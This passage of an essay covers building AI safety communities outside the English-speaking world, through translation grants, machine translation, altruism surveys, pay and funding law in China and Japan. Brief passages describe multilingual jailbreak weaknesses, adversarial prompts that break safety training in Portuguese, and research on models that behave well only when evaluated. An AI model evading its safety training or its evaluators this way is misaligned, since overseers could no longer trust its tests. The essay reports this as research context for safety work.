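Germany also provides the best evidence for Todd's warning about lock-in. A member of the foundation that built the movement there wrote in the replies that the foundation had made avoidable mistakes early on. The public came to see EA as giving to recommended charities and as the practical side of Singer's philosophy, and journalists kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. Both Singer's and MacAskill's books had come out in German, while much of the more advanced material stayed in English. This history fits equally well with the opposite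 complaint, that the movement translated two introductions and then stopped.

In a later comment below the essay, Todd conceded that it had perhaps been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and wished it had put more emphasis on the importance of new languages. Todd still wanted a capable native-speaking team in place before anyone spent heavily, and praised Tianxia, a fellowship in China, as a good example.

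### What the grants paid for

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started paying people to translate articles, podcasts and videos. It shared Todd's political caution about translating into some languages but saw no reason to avoid French, Spanish or Japanese. The staff argued that a translator does a smaller version of the author's work, and can use hindsight to pick the one piece in ten or a hundred that turned out best.

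The funder first asked applicants for as little as five hours a week, then raised the minimum to 20 in March 2023. That November it stopped making part-time grants, having made about 40 worth some $950,000 in total. It said its team was too small to manage so many small projects, and invited applications from full-time teams that would hire translators, check their work and ideally distribute it to readers. The announcement gave no evidence about whether the translations had succeeded.

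By March 2024, Open Philanthropy put the total at $1,545,047. The money went to EA groups in France, Norway, Germany and Japan, to a Brazilian company, and to individuals translating into 13 languages, including Hindi, Persian and Serbian but not Chinese. We therefore can't tell from this effort, the largest of its kind, whether more translation would have helped in China, the country that worried Todd most.

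*EA content in French* reports that one grant paid professionals to translate 16 articles, totaling about 67,000 words, and that French volunteers then reviewed the translations. Good Ventures records that a team called Tlön received $653,072 to translate and distribute material on AI safety and related subjects. Tlön's Spanish site holds over 650,000 words. None of these figures shows how many readers went on to take a course or look for a job.

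In a three-month German translation project, proofreading took longest, and only someone who knew the ideas could do it. The translator had no background in biology, so the organiser had to rewrite most of an article on biological risks. The organiser came to think it better to write introductions from scratch in German and to save translation for scientific texts. Nothing was online yet when the organiser reported these lessons, so there was little evidence yet about readers. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile tried both professional translators and bilingual EA members on Portuguese texts. One judge, who did not know which group had done each translation, found the best work of each about equally good. The trial was small, but it is consistent with the German experience that fewer people can check a translation than write one.

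In *Translations in Brazil*, Ramiro describes using an Open Philanthropy grant to put about 56,100 words of Portuguese online. About 20,000 of those words were a glossary, included partly because a search-engine consultant expected it to attract visitors, but few came. Ramiro concluded that advertisements would probably have brought in more people than new texts, unless a translation supported some larger project. In this case the translations did support one, because the Federal University of Uberlândia was running an online EA course that did not require English, and its students found the Portuguese texts useful.

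Ramiro also thought that most of the likely recruits in Brazil could read English well enough, and that they read Portuguese because their friends do and because it is what appears in their search results and feeds. This would explain why a translation can be useful without recruiting anyone. Another Brazilian in the movement noticed that most local members discovered EA through English sources, often while studying abroad, and that the Portuguese material helped them connect with one another afterwards. Both accounts are personal impressions from people already in the movement, who would rarely meet someone who had given up because their English wasn't good enough.

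### Books in Chinese and Czech

For books, a local publisher normally decides that a title will sell, buys the rights and hires a translator. One reply gave this explanation to a LessWrong user who had asked in October 2020, in *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*, why nobody had translated Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI. The Chinese publisher CITIC did this with Russell's book at about that time. Publishers in Turkey, South Korea, Japan and Ukraine had done the same by 2021, according to *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, also has a Chinese edition, as does Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which won a Chinese prize for imported books, according to CHAI's *"The Alignment Problem" Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024).

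So Chinese readers could buy a leading researcher's case for AI safety, from a major publisher, more than two years before Lao Mein looked for an AI safety field in China and saw none. Lao Mein may have missed some existing work, and a book can take years to influence a career. Still, the book's availability is evidence against the idea that a lack of good translations was holding the field back in China. An experienced EA organiser made a similar point about Japan, where *Doing Good Better* did not do much worse than in English but led to few projects.

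The Czech edition of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* took 20 months. A professional literary translator with no background in the subject worked alone for the first six months and could not understand a few technical passages in the notes. Two AI safety researchers then reviewed the text and corrected places where the translator had chosen an elegant word over an exact one. The translator also found three errors in the original. Afterwards, the translator recommended involving a group of experts from the first chapter, which is possible only in countries that already have such experts.

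### What machine translation changes

Readable drafts have since become very cheap. In *Translating Everything with LLMs*, an AI safety enthusiast used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to translate a long essay into 17 languages for about $45, including programming. Friends who read the translations found the Polish "quite readable", the French accurate but soulless, and the Greek correct but not how a Greek would write.

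Newer research suggests that this is no longer the usual gap between human and machine translation. In the yearly WMT competition, expert raters mark the errors in machine translations and in a human one. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reexamines the rankings. In 2022 and 2023, the human version came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came first in none of three, and ranked eighth of 15 from English into Spanish. The human versions vary in quality, so this doesn't mean that machines beat the best translators, but a field-builder with a small budget wouldn't be hiring the best translators anyway.

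Translation systems still make some odd mistakes. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that most leading systems mistranslate. One sentence is about two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, and three leading systems referred to them as women in their Czech translations. Contributors chose the examples for their difficulty, so the collection doesn't show how often systems mistranslate ordinary text.

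In AI safety, the difficult cases are likely to be terms with no settled translation. In the 17-language trial, Claude translated "alignment" into Polish as *wyrównanie*, which suggests levelling a floor or settling an account. Polish EA members had debated the word at length and chosen *dostosowywanie*, roughly "making suitable", which Claude had listed in its own glossary as a second option but never used. A Polish government document used *wychowywanie*, the word for bringing up a child. The person running the trial was fluent in only one of the 17 languages, Dutch, and learned about the Polish problem from a friend.

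Zouhar and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They attach to each example a rule that names the likely error, such as "the word for nurse must not be feminine". Someone who couldn't have produced the right translation can then check for that error, and so can a model. A Polish researcher could write a similar rule for "alignment" in a minute and apply it to thousands of pages. Models can also do some of the general checking. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks models agree with human raters as closely as the raters agree with each other, though this varies a lot by language and subject. But OKA, a group that pays translators to work on Wikipedia, reports in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that human checking still takes the most time, even though newer models write clearer first drafts.

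Cheap translation also weakens Todd's argument about outdated material, because a team can now retranslate an article whenever the original changes rather than leave an old version online for years. But people's outdated impressions are harder to replace than an article, and a bad first newspaper story does as much damage as it did in 2018.

Chinese media now pick up Western writing on AI safety without help from field-builders. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI gathered more than 60 mainland sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. One was *The Adolescence of Technology* by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. A popular WeChat account summarised it the day after it appeared, and the fellow estimates that coverage of it drew over a million readers. Most sources took no position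 on what they reported. Complete translations may matter less than summaries and discussion. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* looked at the first days after the release of "AI 2027", a scenario about a race to build superintelligence, and found only one full Chinese translation, by Google's Gemini 2.5. The translation had 105 views, while a thread about the scenario on the question-and-answer site Zhihu had 155,480.

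With this much already in circulation, the language barrier does less to explain why the field is missing in 2026 than it did in 2018. In the calculation that starts from 10,000 researchers, removing the English requirement raised the number of intermediaries only from about two to eight. A grantmaker in San Francisco can now read a proposal in Chinese or Portuguese and answer in the same language. But the grantmaker can't learn from a translation whether the applicant's supervisor is any good, or use it to persuade a professor in Wuhan that the grantmaker can judge the work.

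A model can write an argument in good Japanese, but someone who knows the officials or engineers it is meant for also has to choose which argument to send. A New York lawyer who has lived in Tokyo for twelve years wrote in *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* that machine translation makes the choice between English and Japanese less and less relevant. The lawyer thinks the argument fails in Japan when it is made abstractly, with a very small chance of one specific disaster as the reason for urgent action. The lawyer would start instead from a high chance of social disruption and the need to find out more. The lawyer admitted that this generalization about a whole country needed much more support.

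That decision can be politically risky. The Chinese financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. AI Frontiers attributes such cuts mostly to individual writers and editors rather than to state orders. A model asked for a faithful translation would normally keep the paragraph. A Chinese student group that posted the result might then get into trouble over a passage that has little to do with the technical problem it wanted to discuss.

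## Altruistic appeals and local motives

Even an excellent translation of a moral appeal will fail with people who distrust such appeals. Lao Mein thought most Chinese engineers distrusted them. The comments under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* give the reasons in much more detail than the post does, and include objections from several Chinese readers.

### Lao Mein's case

Lao Mein had heard Chinese people call an American childishly naive for going to college in order to change the world. The contempt was for working without pay, not for ambition. Lao Mein wrote that a scientist whose parents were factory workers and whose grandparents were peasants knows very well that people can change the world. But volunteering at a charity was seen as admitting that nobody would pay for your time, since anyone whose time is valuable can sell it. Extra effort for an employer was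 different because employers reward it. Donating was also seen as naive. Lao Mein had once lived on $12,000 a year, in a family that had earlier managed on a fraction of that, and saw no reason to give money to people who now live better than the family had.

Lao Mein had also talked to colleagues about the risks of AI. They rarely denied the problem or played it down. Usually they said it sounded interesting and that they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, then shrugged and went back to work. This is the most informative evidence in the thread, because it concerns AI risk itself rather than charity in general. It suggests that these engineers needed a well-paid job offer more than they needed persuading. But Lao Mein doesn't say how many colleagues there were, or whether anyone had tried a moral appeal on them, so their reaction can't show that such an appeal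 would have driven them away.

Lao Mein's follow-up post, *AI Safety in China*, doesn't explain why Chinese researchers so dislike promising never to make AI more capable. One likely reason is that researchers who make this promise give up most of the well-paid jobs in their profession, and get nothing in return where safety jobs hardly exist.

### Replies from Chinese readers

One emigrant's interview on AI safety in *Sanlian Life Week*, a general-interest weekly, drew more than 100,000 views. A few readers then got in touch because they were interested in AI safety or EA. Most recruitment works this way, reaching many people and drawing in a few. The emigrant reported no scornful comments, although Lao Mein's account would lead one to expect some.

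Another reader was surprised that anyone thought altruism was foreign to China. Chinese textbooks praise Lei Feng, a soldier the Communist Party made into a model of selflessness. Educated people also know a classical line about being the first in the world to worry and the last to be happy, which the podcaster Liang Wendao has called a large part of his outlook. The reader expected a Chinese audio series on nuclear war, pandemics and AI to find a willing audience, but admitted to perhaps spending too much time on Chinese media and not enough talking to Chinese people.

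Chinese readers disagreed about which Western ideas put people off. One wrote that Chinese people back away from the stranger parts of EA, such as uploading minds to computers or extending life, and respond to a plain argument for the survival of the species. Lao Mein replied that uploading and life extension were far easier to promote than ending factory farming, because people were bothered by the altruism rather than the technology. If two Chinese users of the same forum disagree about this, "the Chinese mindset" is a poor basis for a recruitment strategy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* rejects the idea of such a mindset. It follows three Chinese scientists whose comments over the years covered both immediate concerns and future risks, and argues that people's particular anxieties vary with place and time but the sentiments behind them are widely shared.

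### What surveys find about altruism

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared altruism in 76 countries. In 2012 the polling company Gallup surveyed representative samples, including 2,574 people in China, 1,000 in Japan, 1,003 in Brazil and 1,072 in the United States. Interviewers asked people how much they would donate to a good cause if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros, or a similar sum relative to local incomes, and how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return. The researchers combined the answers into one score, with a world average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

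On this scale, the United States, Canada and Australia together averaged 0.26, South and East Asia 0.13, Western Europe −0.04 and Latin America −0.05. Britain, EA's second-largest base, is in Western Europe, where people described themselves as slightly less altruistic than people in Asia did. The gap between Asia and the three English-speaking countries is also small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of about the same width, a randomly chosen Asian respondent would outscore a randomly chosen North American or Australian about 46% of the time.

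The Asian average covers thirteen countries, from Pakistan to Japan. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* describes altruism there as high on average but varied from country to country, so the average doesn't show where China or Japan stands. But differences between countries account for only about 12% of the variation in altruism among individuals. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, though the researchers are confident that country differences would still account for less than half without it. A new field needs only a few hundred recruits, so the large differences among people within China matter more than the national average.

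The survey also offers some evidence about the mathematically minded people field-builders want to recruit. Falk and colleagues asked people to rate how good they were at maths on an 11-point scale. In China, each extra point was associated with an altruism score about 0.056 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for age and sex. The figure was 0.052 in Japan and 0.026 in both Brazil and the United States. A five-point difference in China therefore corresponds to more than a quarter of a standard deviation in altruism. People who rate their maths highly may simply rate their generosity highly too. Still, the data don't suggest that mathematically minded people in China are unusually selfish.

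How countries rank on altruism depends heavily on the question asked. The World Values Survey asks how important it is to do something for the good of society, which is closer to the appeal that AI safety groups make. Across 35 countries, the answers correlated only weakly with the altruism scores (0.20), and this could easily have arisen by chance. In *Sociodemographic variation and childhood predictors of showing love and care for others*, people in 22 countries and territories rated how much they show love and care. The average was 8.08 out of 10, and only Japan and Hong Kong fell below 7. That could mean that people there care less, show it less, or are more modest when an interviewer asks.

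### Lost wallets and unsent emails

Surveys rely on self-reports, but a well-known experiment that Alain Cohn and three colleagues published in 2019 measured behavior. Researchers handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. The main outcome was whether the recipient emailed the owner, not whether the wallet came back, according to Silicon Canals. Worldwide, 40% of recipients emailed when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held a modest amount. Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows* reports that Switzerland and Norway ranked highest and China lowest, just below Morocco and Peru.

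This result seems to support Lao Mein, but email is a poor test of honesty in China. Participants in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty* (2025) said they were much more likely to put a WeChat account than an email address on their belongings. In 2023 a Chinese team repeated the experiment in China and also checked how many wallets it could recover. According to FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, a record of attempts to replicate the study, people sent emails at a rate similar to the original, but judging by the wallets recovered, they were significantly more honest than Cohn's team had reported. FORRT lists the outcome as mixed. Some of the people whom the first study counted as dishonest had probably kept the wallet safe and waited for its owner.

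The two teams then argued about why. The Chinese researchers linked safekeeping to collectivism, the weight people give to their group. The original team replied that this link came from an error in the statistical model and disappeared once they corrected it. They also objected that the Chinese researchers had revealed who they were before asking employees about honesty. Neither objection changes the number of wallets recovered. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a blog post defending the Chinese team, relays the team's answer that several employees shared responsibility for the wallet in 81% of cases, which might explain why no single person wrote to the owner.

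Even a perfect version of this experiment would be weak evidence about recruitment. A receptionist who looks after a stranger's wallet gives up very little, whereas a researcher who leaves a well-paid job at an AI company may give up half their salary or more. Motives may also vary by country. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty* reports that Cohn's team found two motives in the United States, Britain and Poland: concern for the owner and reluctance to feel like a thief. The same paper found somewhat different motives in China.

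### Distrust of people who advertise their altruism

People may respond coldly to a moral appeal because they aren't very altruistic, or because they have learned to suspect those who make such appeals. The thread contains more support for the second explanation, some of it from Lao Mein.

Lao Mein wrote that parents and teachers regularly take Chinese children aside and remind them that public displays of virtue are "LARP" (live-action role-play), meaning a pretence. This would explain how textbooks can be full of Lei Feng while engineers laugh at volunteers. Another commenter thought that most Communist campaigns to make people more altruistic had taught them to pretend, which cast suspicion on anyone who behaved generously. A commenter on the May post wrote that most Chinese families have recent memories of sophisticated people who claimed moral superiority and then cheated them. This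 commenter expected most people to have nothing against an altruist who didn't claim status or moral authority.

These are recollections and guesses, and several of the commenters may not be Chinese. But any suspicion among Chinese people seems to be of those who preach, since some survey evidence makes a general lack of trust look unlikely. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings*, quoting the World Values Survey, reports that people in China averaged 6.9 on a ten-point scale where 10 means that most people would try to be fair, compared with 6.1 in Mexico and 5.7 in the United States.

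The two explanations call for different remedies. If Chinese engineers cared little about others, moral arguments would fail whoever made them, and only appeals to self-interest would work. If they distrust people who moralize, a research group that does useful work and says little about its virtue could attract people who care a great deal. A movement with "altruism" in its name starts at a disadvantage here. The November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised to give away his fortune, can only have made this worse. A research group could test the two explanations by advertising the same job twice, once as a chance to protect humanity and once as a hard technical problem, and comparing the number of applicants and their reasons for applying.

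EA and its Chinese critics also agree on more than either might expect. One commenter noted that effective altruists, too, think it naive to volunteer at the local charity, because the same hours could usually do more good elsewhere. Another observed that EA organisations try to pay people well and tell them not to burn out. An engineer in Shenzhen might approve of both attitudes without any appeal to altruism.

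This suspicion also arises outside China. A Brazilian organiser heard that, in the months after FTX failed, some professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers that AI safety was unrigorous and resembled a doomsday cult.

### Future generations and present needs

In poorer countries, the moral appeal also competes with more visible moral claims. The Brazilian organiser had worked on Condor Camp, which looked for talented students in Brazil, and had talked with dozens of people who ran similar projects in low- and middle-income countries. Until late 2022, most of them presented AI as a longtermist cause, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Students heard about the interests of people who might live in a thousand years, in places where many people lacked decent schools and hospitals. Many organisers disliked this argument when they tried to use it, and some projects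 responded by playing down AI in favour of causes that were more obviously relevant.

The organiser found it worked better to start with familiar problems. COVID had closed schools, overwhelmed hospitals and slowed economic growth, so an audience in São Paulo could see how an unlikely global disaster would damage everything else they cared about. The subject also needed less introduction after ChatGPT came out and well-known scientists began to warn about AI in early 2023. Brazil's national news even covered the risk of extinction. This suggests that much of the earlier resistance was to a long chain of reasoning about the distant future, which field-builders could now leave out.

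Income may matter within countries as well. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* finds that richer people tend to be more prosocial in most of the 76 countries it covers. In 69 of them, people with higher incomes were more inclined to return favours. These are correlations, so they can't show that higher income makes people more prosocial, but they fit a remark in the Chinese thread that people look after strangers only when they have money and time to spare.

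The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are prominent among critics who object to the argument itself and not just to its timing. They argue that talk of existential risk takes attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom existing AI systems already hurt, for example through biased decisions or surveillance, and that it spreads Silicon Valley's preoccupations as if everyone shared them.

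One cause can displace another only if both draw on the same limited resource. The argument for displacement is weak for money in Latin America, where most AI safety funding has come from foreign donors close to EA. They would probably otherwise have spent it on other global risks, not on bias in Brazilian credit scoring. The causes are more likely to compete for attention, because a parliament holds only so many hearings on AI and a newspaper quotes only so many experts. The critique affects recruitment whether or not it is correct. A professor in Bogotá who has spent ten years studying algorithmic discrimination will not be keen to join a field that seems to regard that work as a distraction.

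### Pay and prestige

Lao Mein proposed hiring people instead of making moral appeals, and guessed that ten graduates doing technical alignment work in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing. The best way to give a field high status, in this view, is to overpay its researchers and let them tell their friends. A high salary is better evidence than a speech that somebody thinks alignment is important, because the employer has to spend money. It also shows students that they could have a career in the field, and professors that their graduates could find work there.

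From there the effect could reach the government. Lao Mein said Chinese officials take their ideas from expert opinion, engineer friends and the general mood among scientists in a field. A group of respected alignment researchers would change that mood in a way that foreign essays cannot. Lao Mein considered this change in mood more urgent than any results the researchers might produce.

The sums are modest. In 2023, Lao Mein thought $50,000 to $100,000 a year was a lot for someone with a doctorate in the field, and that competent graduates with skills a Western employer would want cost about $30,000. These are one person's guesses, but if they were roughly right, ten such graduates would have cost $300,000 a year in wages, so the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy spent on translations would have paid them for about five years. Top researchers were much more expensive, perhaps a few million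 dollars each.

The main objection to high salaries is that they attract people who are motivated by money. One commenter pointed out that it is easy to say one would work on alignment for good pay. The commenter added that earlier field-building had already drawn complaints about weak recruits who made no progress on the core problem, which is roughly how to control systems more capable than their makers. Many clever people never grasp what makes this problem hard, and a researcher who has come for the money has a strong incentive to choose a topic that yields quick publications instead. Lao Mein's suggestion, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), was attractive partly because outsiders could easily understand it.

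This is a serious problem if the aim is to solve alignment, but a smaller one if the aim is to create a respectable profession in which a few people will take on the hardest questions. Moral appeals do not reliably avoid it either. The organiser from Condor Camp knew of people from poorer countries who had been persuaded by the arguments for AI safety, gone abroad for safety fellowships, and ended up in laboratories making AI more capable. Another reader of Lao Mein's post remarked that what Chinese people say about money closely matches what Western people do about it.

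An employer can also screen applicants, for example by giving them part of the real problem and seeing whether they notice why the obvious solution fails. But judging the answers takes experienced supervisors, who are scarce even in London and the Bay Area. If a rich funder hired ten graduates in Shanghai with nobody to direct them, they might just write papers on that year's fashionable topics.

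### Engineering and national standing

Engineering arguments avoid the preaching and some of the expense. A Westerner who had done business in China wrote in the thread that emotional appeals from Western intellectuals get little response there, but that senior officials, many of them trained as engineers, readily discuss safety, side effects and the behaviour of complex systems in private. This is one person's impression of a small group.

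An engineering framing attracts people who already know how to test and repair things, but reliability work deals best with failures that show up in tests. The worst scenarios in AI safety involve a system that behaves well while people are watching, and an engineer whose job is to reduce a chatbot's error rate may never think about that. The framing doesn't rule out work on such problems, though. Chinese papers on them now exist, including a 2025 paper on models that behave differently during evaluations, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes as closely parallel to Western work.

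Appeals to national standing are powerful but harder to control. Lao Mein wrote that Chinese people reacted to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by worrying about falling behind. He added that for China, a tie in AI would count as a loss. One commenter wanted to spread the message that reckless Western companies were moving ahead while China regulated wisely. Another replied that people would remember only that the West was moving ahead, and conclude that China should speed up.

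Someone else proposed expressing the problem in the set phrases the Party uses to communicate its priorities to officials. "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" would become "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics." An official could repeat the new sentence safely, but it leaves out part of the problem, since the difficulty is making a system reliably pursue any values at all. A critic of the idea recalled that after the US government set aside money for nanotechnology, scientists relabelled their existing work to get a share. Money for "AI with Chinese characteristics" could easily end up paying for censorship filters. Lao Mein advised Westerners against borrowing Party slogans.

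The same trouble can arise in countries far behind the leaders in AI. The Brazilian organiser expected many developing countries to approach AI as something to keep up with. Brazilian presidents of the left and the right have treated environmental protection as a luxury for rich countries, and AI safety could get the same reception. A field-builder who presented safety research as a way to catch up would probably win support, but some of it would go to building more powerful models.

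### Sovereignty and antropofagia

In Latin America, the public debate about AI is mostly about bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on models that foreign companies build, partly from the region's own data. Losing control to a superintelligent machine seems remote from these concerns. A Brazilian researcher who has mapped AI safety work in the region suggests that "gradual disempowerment" connects them to loss of control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2025, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because each improvement in AI makes human participation a little less necessary.

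Latin Americans have a long tradition of writing about dependency, in which a country can no longer run its own affairs because others own the infrastructure. Gradual disempowerment describes something similar happening to people everywhere, with machines in place of foreign companies. The comparison lets a sociologist in Lima or a civil servant in Brasília approach the subject without giving up what they already care about. But it can also mislead, because even if a country owned its data centres and trained its own models, its citizens could still lose influence to those models.

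LatamGPT illustrates the problem. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, coordinates this open language model and trains it on regional texts in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages. A regional development bank and Amazon's cloud division helped fund it, and the president of Chile attended the launch. The researcher who made the map looked for systematic safety tests of the model and found none. An appeal to sovereignty can evidently attract presidents and large funders, but in this case their support was for the model rather than for safety work.

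The same researcher prefers a middle course between joining Northern institutions and building separate ones, and calls it *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term from the Brazilian modernists of the 1920s. They thought an artist should eat and digest a foreign influence and make something new from it, rather than worship or refuse it. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed this up in the pun "Tupi or not Tupi", which refers to an indigenous people of Brazil. In AI safety, this means taking methods from laboratories in California or London and adapting them to questions that Latin Americans have reason to ask.

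Most of the region's AI bills fall short of this standard. They cite the European Union's AI Act as their model and copy its protections against harmful uses, but none contains a provision on loss of control. The antropofagia framing turns an outsider's position into a source of pride. It will appeal most to people who already know Brazilian cultural history, and it is less useful to a student who wants to know what to work on next week.

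### Safety failures in local languages

Multilingual safety gives that student an answer. Companies train models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, and the training often works less well outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with test scores for models from 2022 and 2023, where 100 means that every answer was harmless. An early version of ChatGPT scored 99 in English, 79 in Japanese and 63 in Bengali. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69 across ten languages, which hid the gap between its 94 in English and 18 in Bengali. Current models are much better in general, but the review found that few developers described any work on the problem. Of 24 leading models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports mentioned safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

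The research is just as lopsided. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main language-processing conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024 and discarded the 28% that were not about safety. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they had studied, whereas every other paper did. Researchers usually examined Chinese, Arabic or Spanish as part of a comparison of many languages and seldom studied any of them in depth.

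These counts leave out the big machine learning conferences, where much alignment work appears. The review also involved the research laboratory of Cohere, an AI company that builds multilingual models. But the gap is so large that a different selection of conferences would probably not close it.

This neglect gives local researchers an opportunity. In South-East Asia, "banana" can be an insult for someone of Asian descent who has adopted Western values, and a filter designed in California would probably miss it. Native speakers therefore have an advantage over researchers at the leading laboratories, which is rare in AI. They can do this work without accepting longtermism or moving abroad, and the results matter to people around them.

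The best Brazilian example is MiJaBench, a set of tests in English and Portuguese from researchers at the Federal University of Goiás. It uses hostile prompts aimed at different minority groups to try to break through a model's safety training. The researchers found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which group the request targets. They call this the "Selective Safety Trap", because a developer who tested only a few groups, or looked only at the average result, could wrongly conclude that a model is safe. MiJaBench is a fair example of antropofagia in practice because it applies adversarial testing, a standard method of the leading laboratories, to a problem that also matters to critics who say present harms are neglected.

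However, this framing has its own bias. Most of the papers in the review by Yong and colleagues concern toxic language, prejudice, false statements or ways around a model's refusals. Someone who enters the field this way may spend a career on what models say and never study what they might do if people lost control of them. The two subjects overlap when a dangerous request that fails in English succeeds in Portuguese, since the person asking might want help with a weapon rather than an insult. Even so, much remains to be done. Nobody has yet built a Spanish safety test on the scale of MiJaBench, and the researcher who mapped the region found no test of jailbreaks or hate speech in any of its indigenous languages.

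## Getting foreign money to local researchers: the case of Japan

A Brazilian student who wants to build a safety test in an indigenous language, or a Japanese engineer who wants to study how models deceive their testers, needs an income while doing it. Few employers outside the United States and Britain pay for such work, so the money usually has to come from abroad, as most of it does in Latin America.

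The most detailed account of what goes wrong in getting foreign money to local researchers is *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan* (Koskinen, 2026). Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, spent about 120 hours going through the finances and grant applications of Japanese AI safety groups and independent researchers. The paper offers estimates rather than a formal survey. Koskinen calls them "estimates by an interested party", since AI Safety Tokyo is one of the groups that would benefit from more funding.

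### Where grants fail

Some researchers in Japan don't know that foreign grants for AI safety exist. Many others have heard only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, which pools money from many donors. Even what they know may be out of date, because the Long-Term Future Fund now seems to operate as the Transformative AI Fund.

People who know where to apply may decide it isn't worth the effort. Koskinen estimates that winning one grant from a Western source takes 50 to 200 hours in total, and most successful research grants have covered only 6 to 12 months. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so getting a six-month grant could take up to a fifth as long as the work it funds, and the researcher would then have to start again. Some independent researchers have decided they would rather have a secure job at an ordinary company. Others never apply,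 because they expect to need ten or more attempts and have watched their friends fail.

People who do apply have to convince a grantmaker who has probably never heard of them or their references. Volunteers are at a further disadvantage because they often haven't had time to work out what they would do in a full-time post, so their plans look vague. An intermediary could help with both problems.

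According to Koskinen, some people in Japan can't lawfully or practically receive a foreign grant for visa, tax or banking reasons, and no Japanese organisation has been available to receive it for them. For instance, a foreigner whose visa is tied to a particular job may not be free to live on a research grant. Individuals can also wait longer than charities. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds gave priority to American and British charities at two of its funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and asked everyone else to allow extra time (*Evaluation Process Update*).

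Koskinen ranks these legal and banking obstacles last among the five most common reasons people in Japan go unfunded. They probably rank higher in China and India, where the law restricts foreign grants directly. According to an applicant's question on the EA Forum, *Additional Scrutiny for Indian Applicants*, the EA Funds application form has required people to say whether they are applying from either country, because their grants need a longer legal and administrative review.

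### China's law on overseas non-profits

China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, drafted the country's law on overseas non-governmental organisations. The legislature's standing committee passed it in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, according to NPC Observer's *Managing the Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations in Mainland China*, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. It covers foundations, think tanks and other non-profits founded abroad, which would include nearly every Western funder of AI safety.

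Under the law's official English text, a foreign non-profit may not pay any organisation or individual in mainland China to carry out activities on its behalf unless it has a registered office there or an official record of a temporary activity. The police can also punish people who knowingly take the money, by confiscating it, issuing a warning and, in serious cases, detaining those responsible for up to ten days. *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the ban as covering any acceptance of funds from a foreign non-profit that has neither registered nor filed. A lawyer might argue that an independent researcher with a grant isn't acting on the funder's behalf, but few researchers would want to test that narrower reading.

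To open an office in China, a foreign non-profit must have been active abroad for at least two years and must find a Chinese government department or approved body to sponsor it before it can register with the police. Morgan Lewis explains that sponsors are hard to find because the law leaves their duties and deadlines unclear and officials worry about being liable for what the non-profits do. In March 2026, China had 728 of these offices across all causes.

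A temporary activity can last up to a year. The funder needs a Chinese partner, which must be a state body, a public institution or one of two kinds of officially recognised organisation. The partner files the papers at least 15 days in advance, and the money goes through its bank account. A private research group would therefore normally need a university or similar institution to take responsibility for the grant.

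Universities have an easier route. The law leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between institutes for natural science or engineering, to separate regulations. A Californian professor may therefore be able to work with a colleague in Beijing on a project that a Californian foundation couldn't simply pay for. Technology organisations in Shanghai's Lin-gang Special Area also have a new exception. Since January 2026, the area's authorities have been able to act as their sponsors. An AI testing organisation might qualify, but one that works on AI policy would have to worry about the national ban on funding political activities.

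This law adds a possible explanation for why Zhu Xiaohu was still paying for CSAGI's alignment research himself. Nobody in the thread under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* confirmed Lao Mein's guess that the founder and potential Chinese donors were each waiting for the other to get in touch. The comments show that a funder could easily have missed the group, whose website had been down for a while. Few grantmakers could judge its work without help, because it applied model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to the "ontological crisis", the problem of what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes.

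Even if a Western foundation had found CSAGI, sending it money directly could have put Zhu at legal risk. This law would not have applied to Chinese donors giving their own money, so it is still plausible that CSAGI received none from them because nobody asked or offered. An introduction might have been enough to get CSAGI Chinese money, but Western money would also have required a willing institution and a lawyer.

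### India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act

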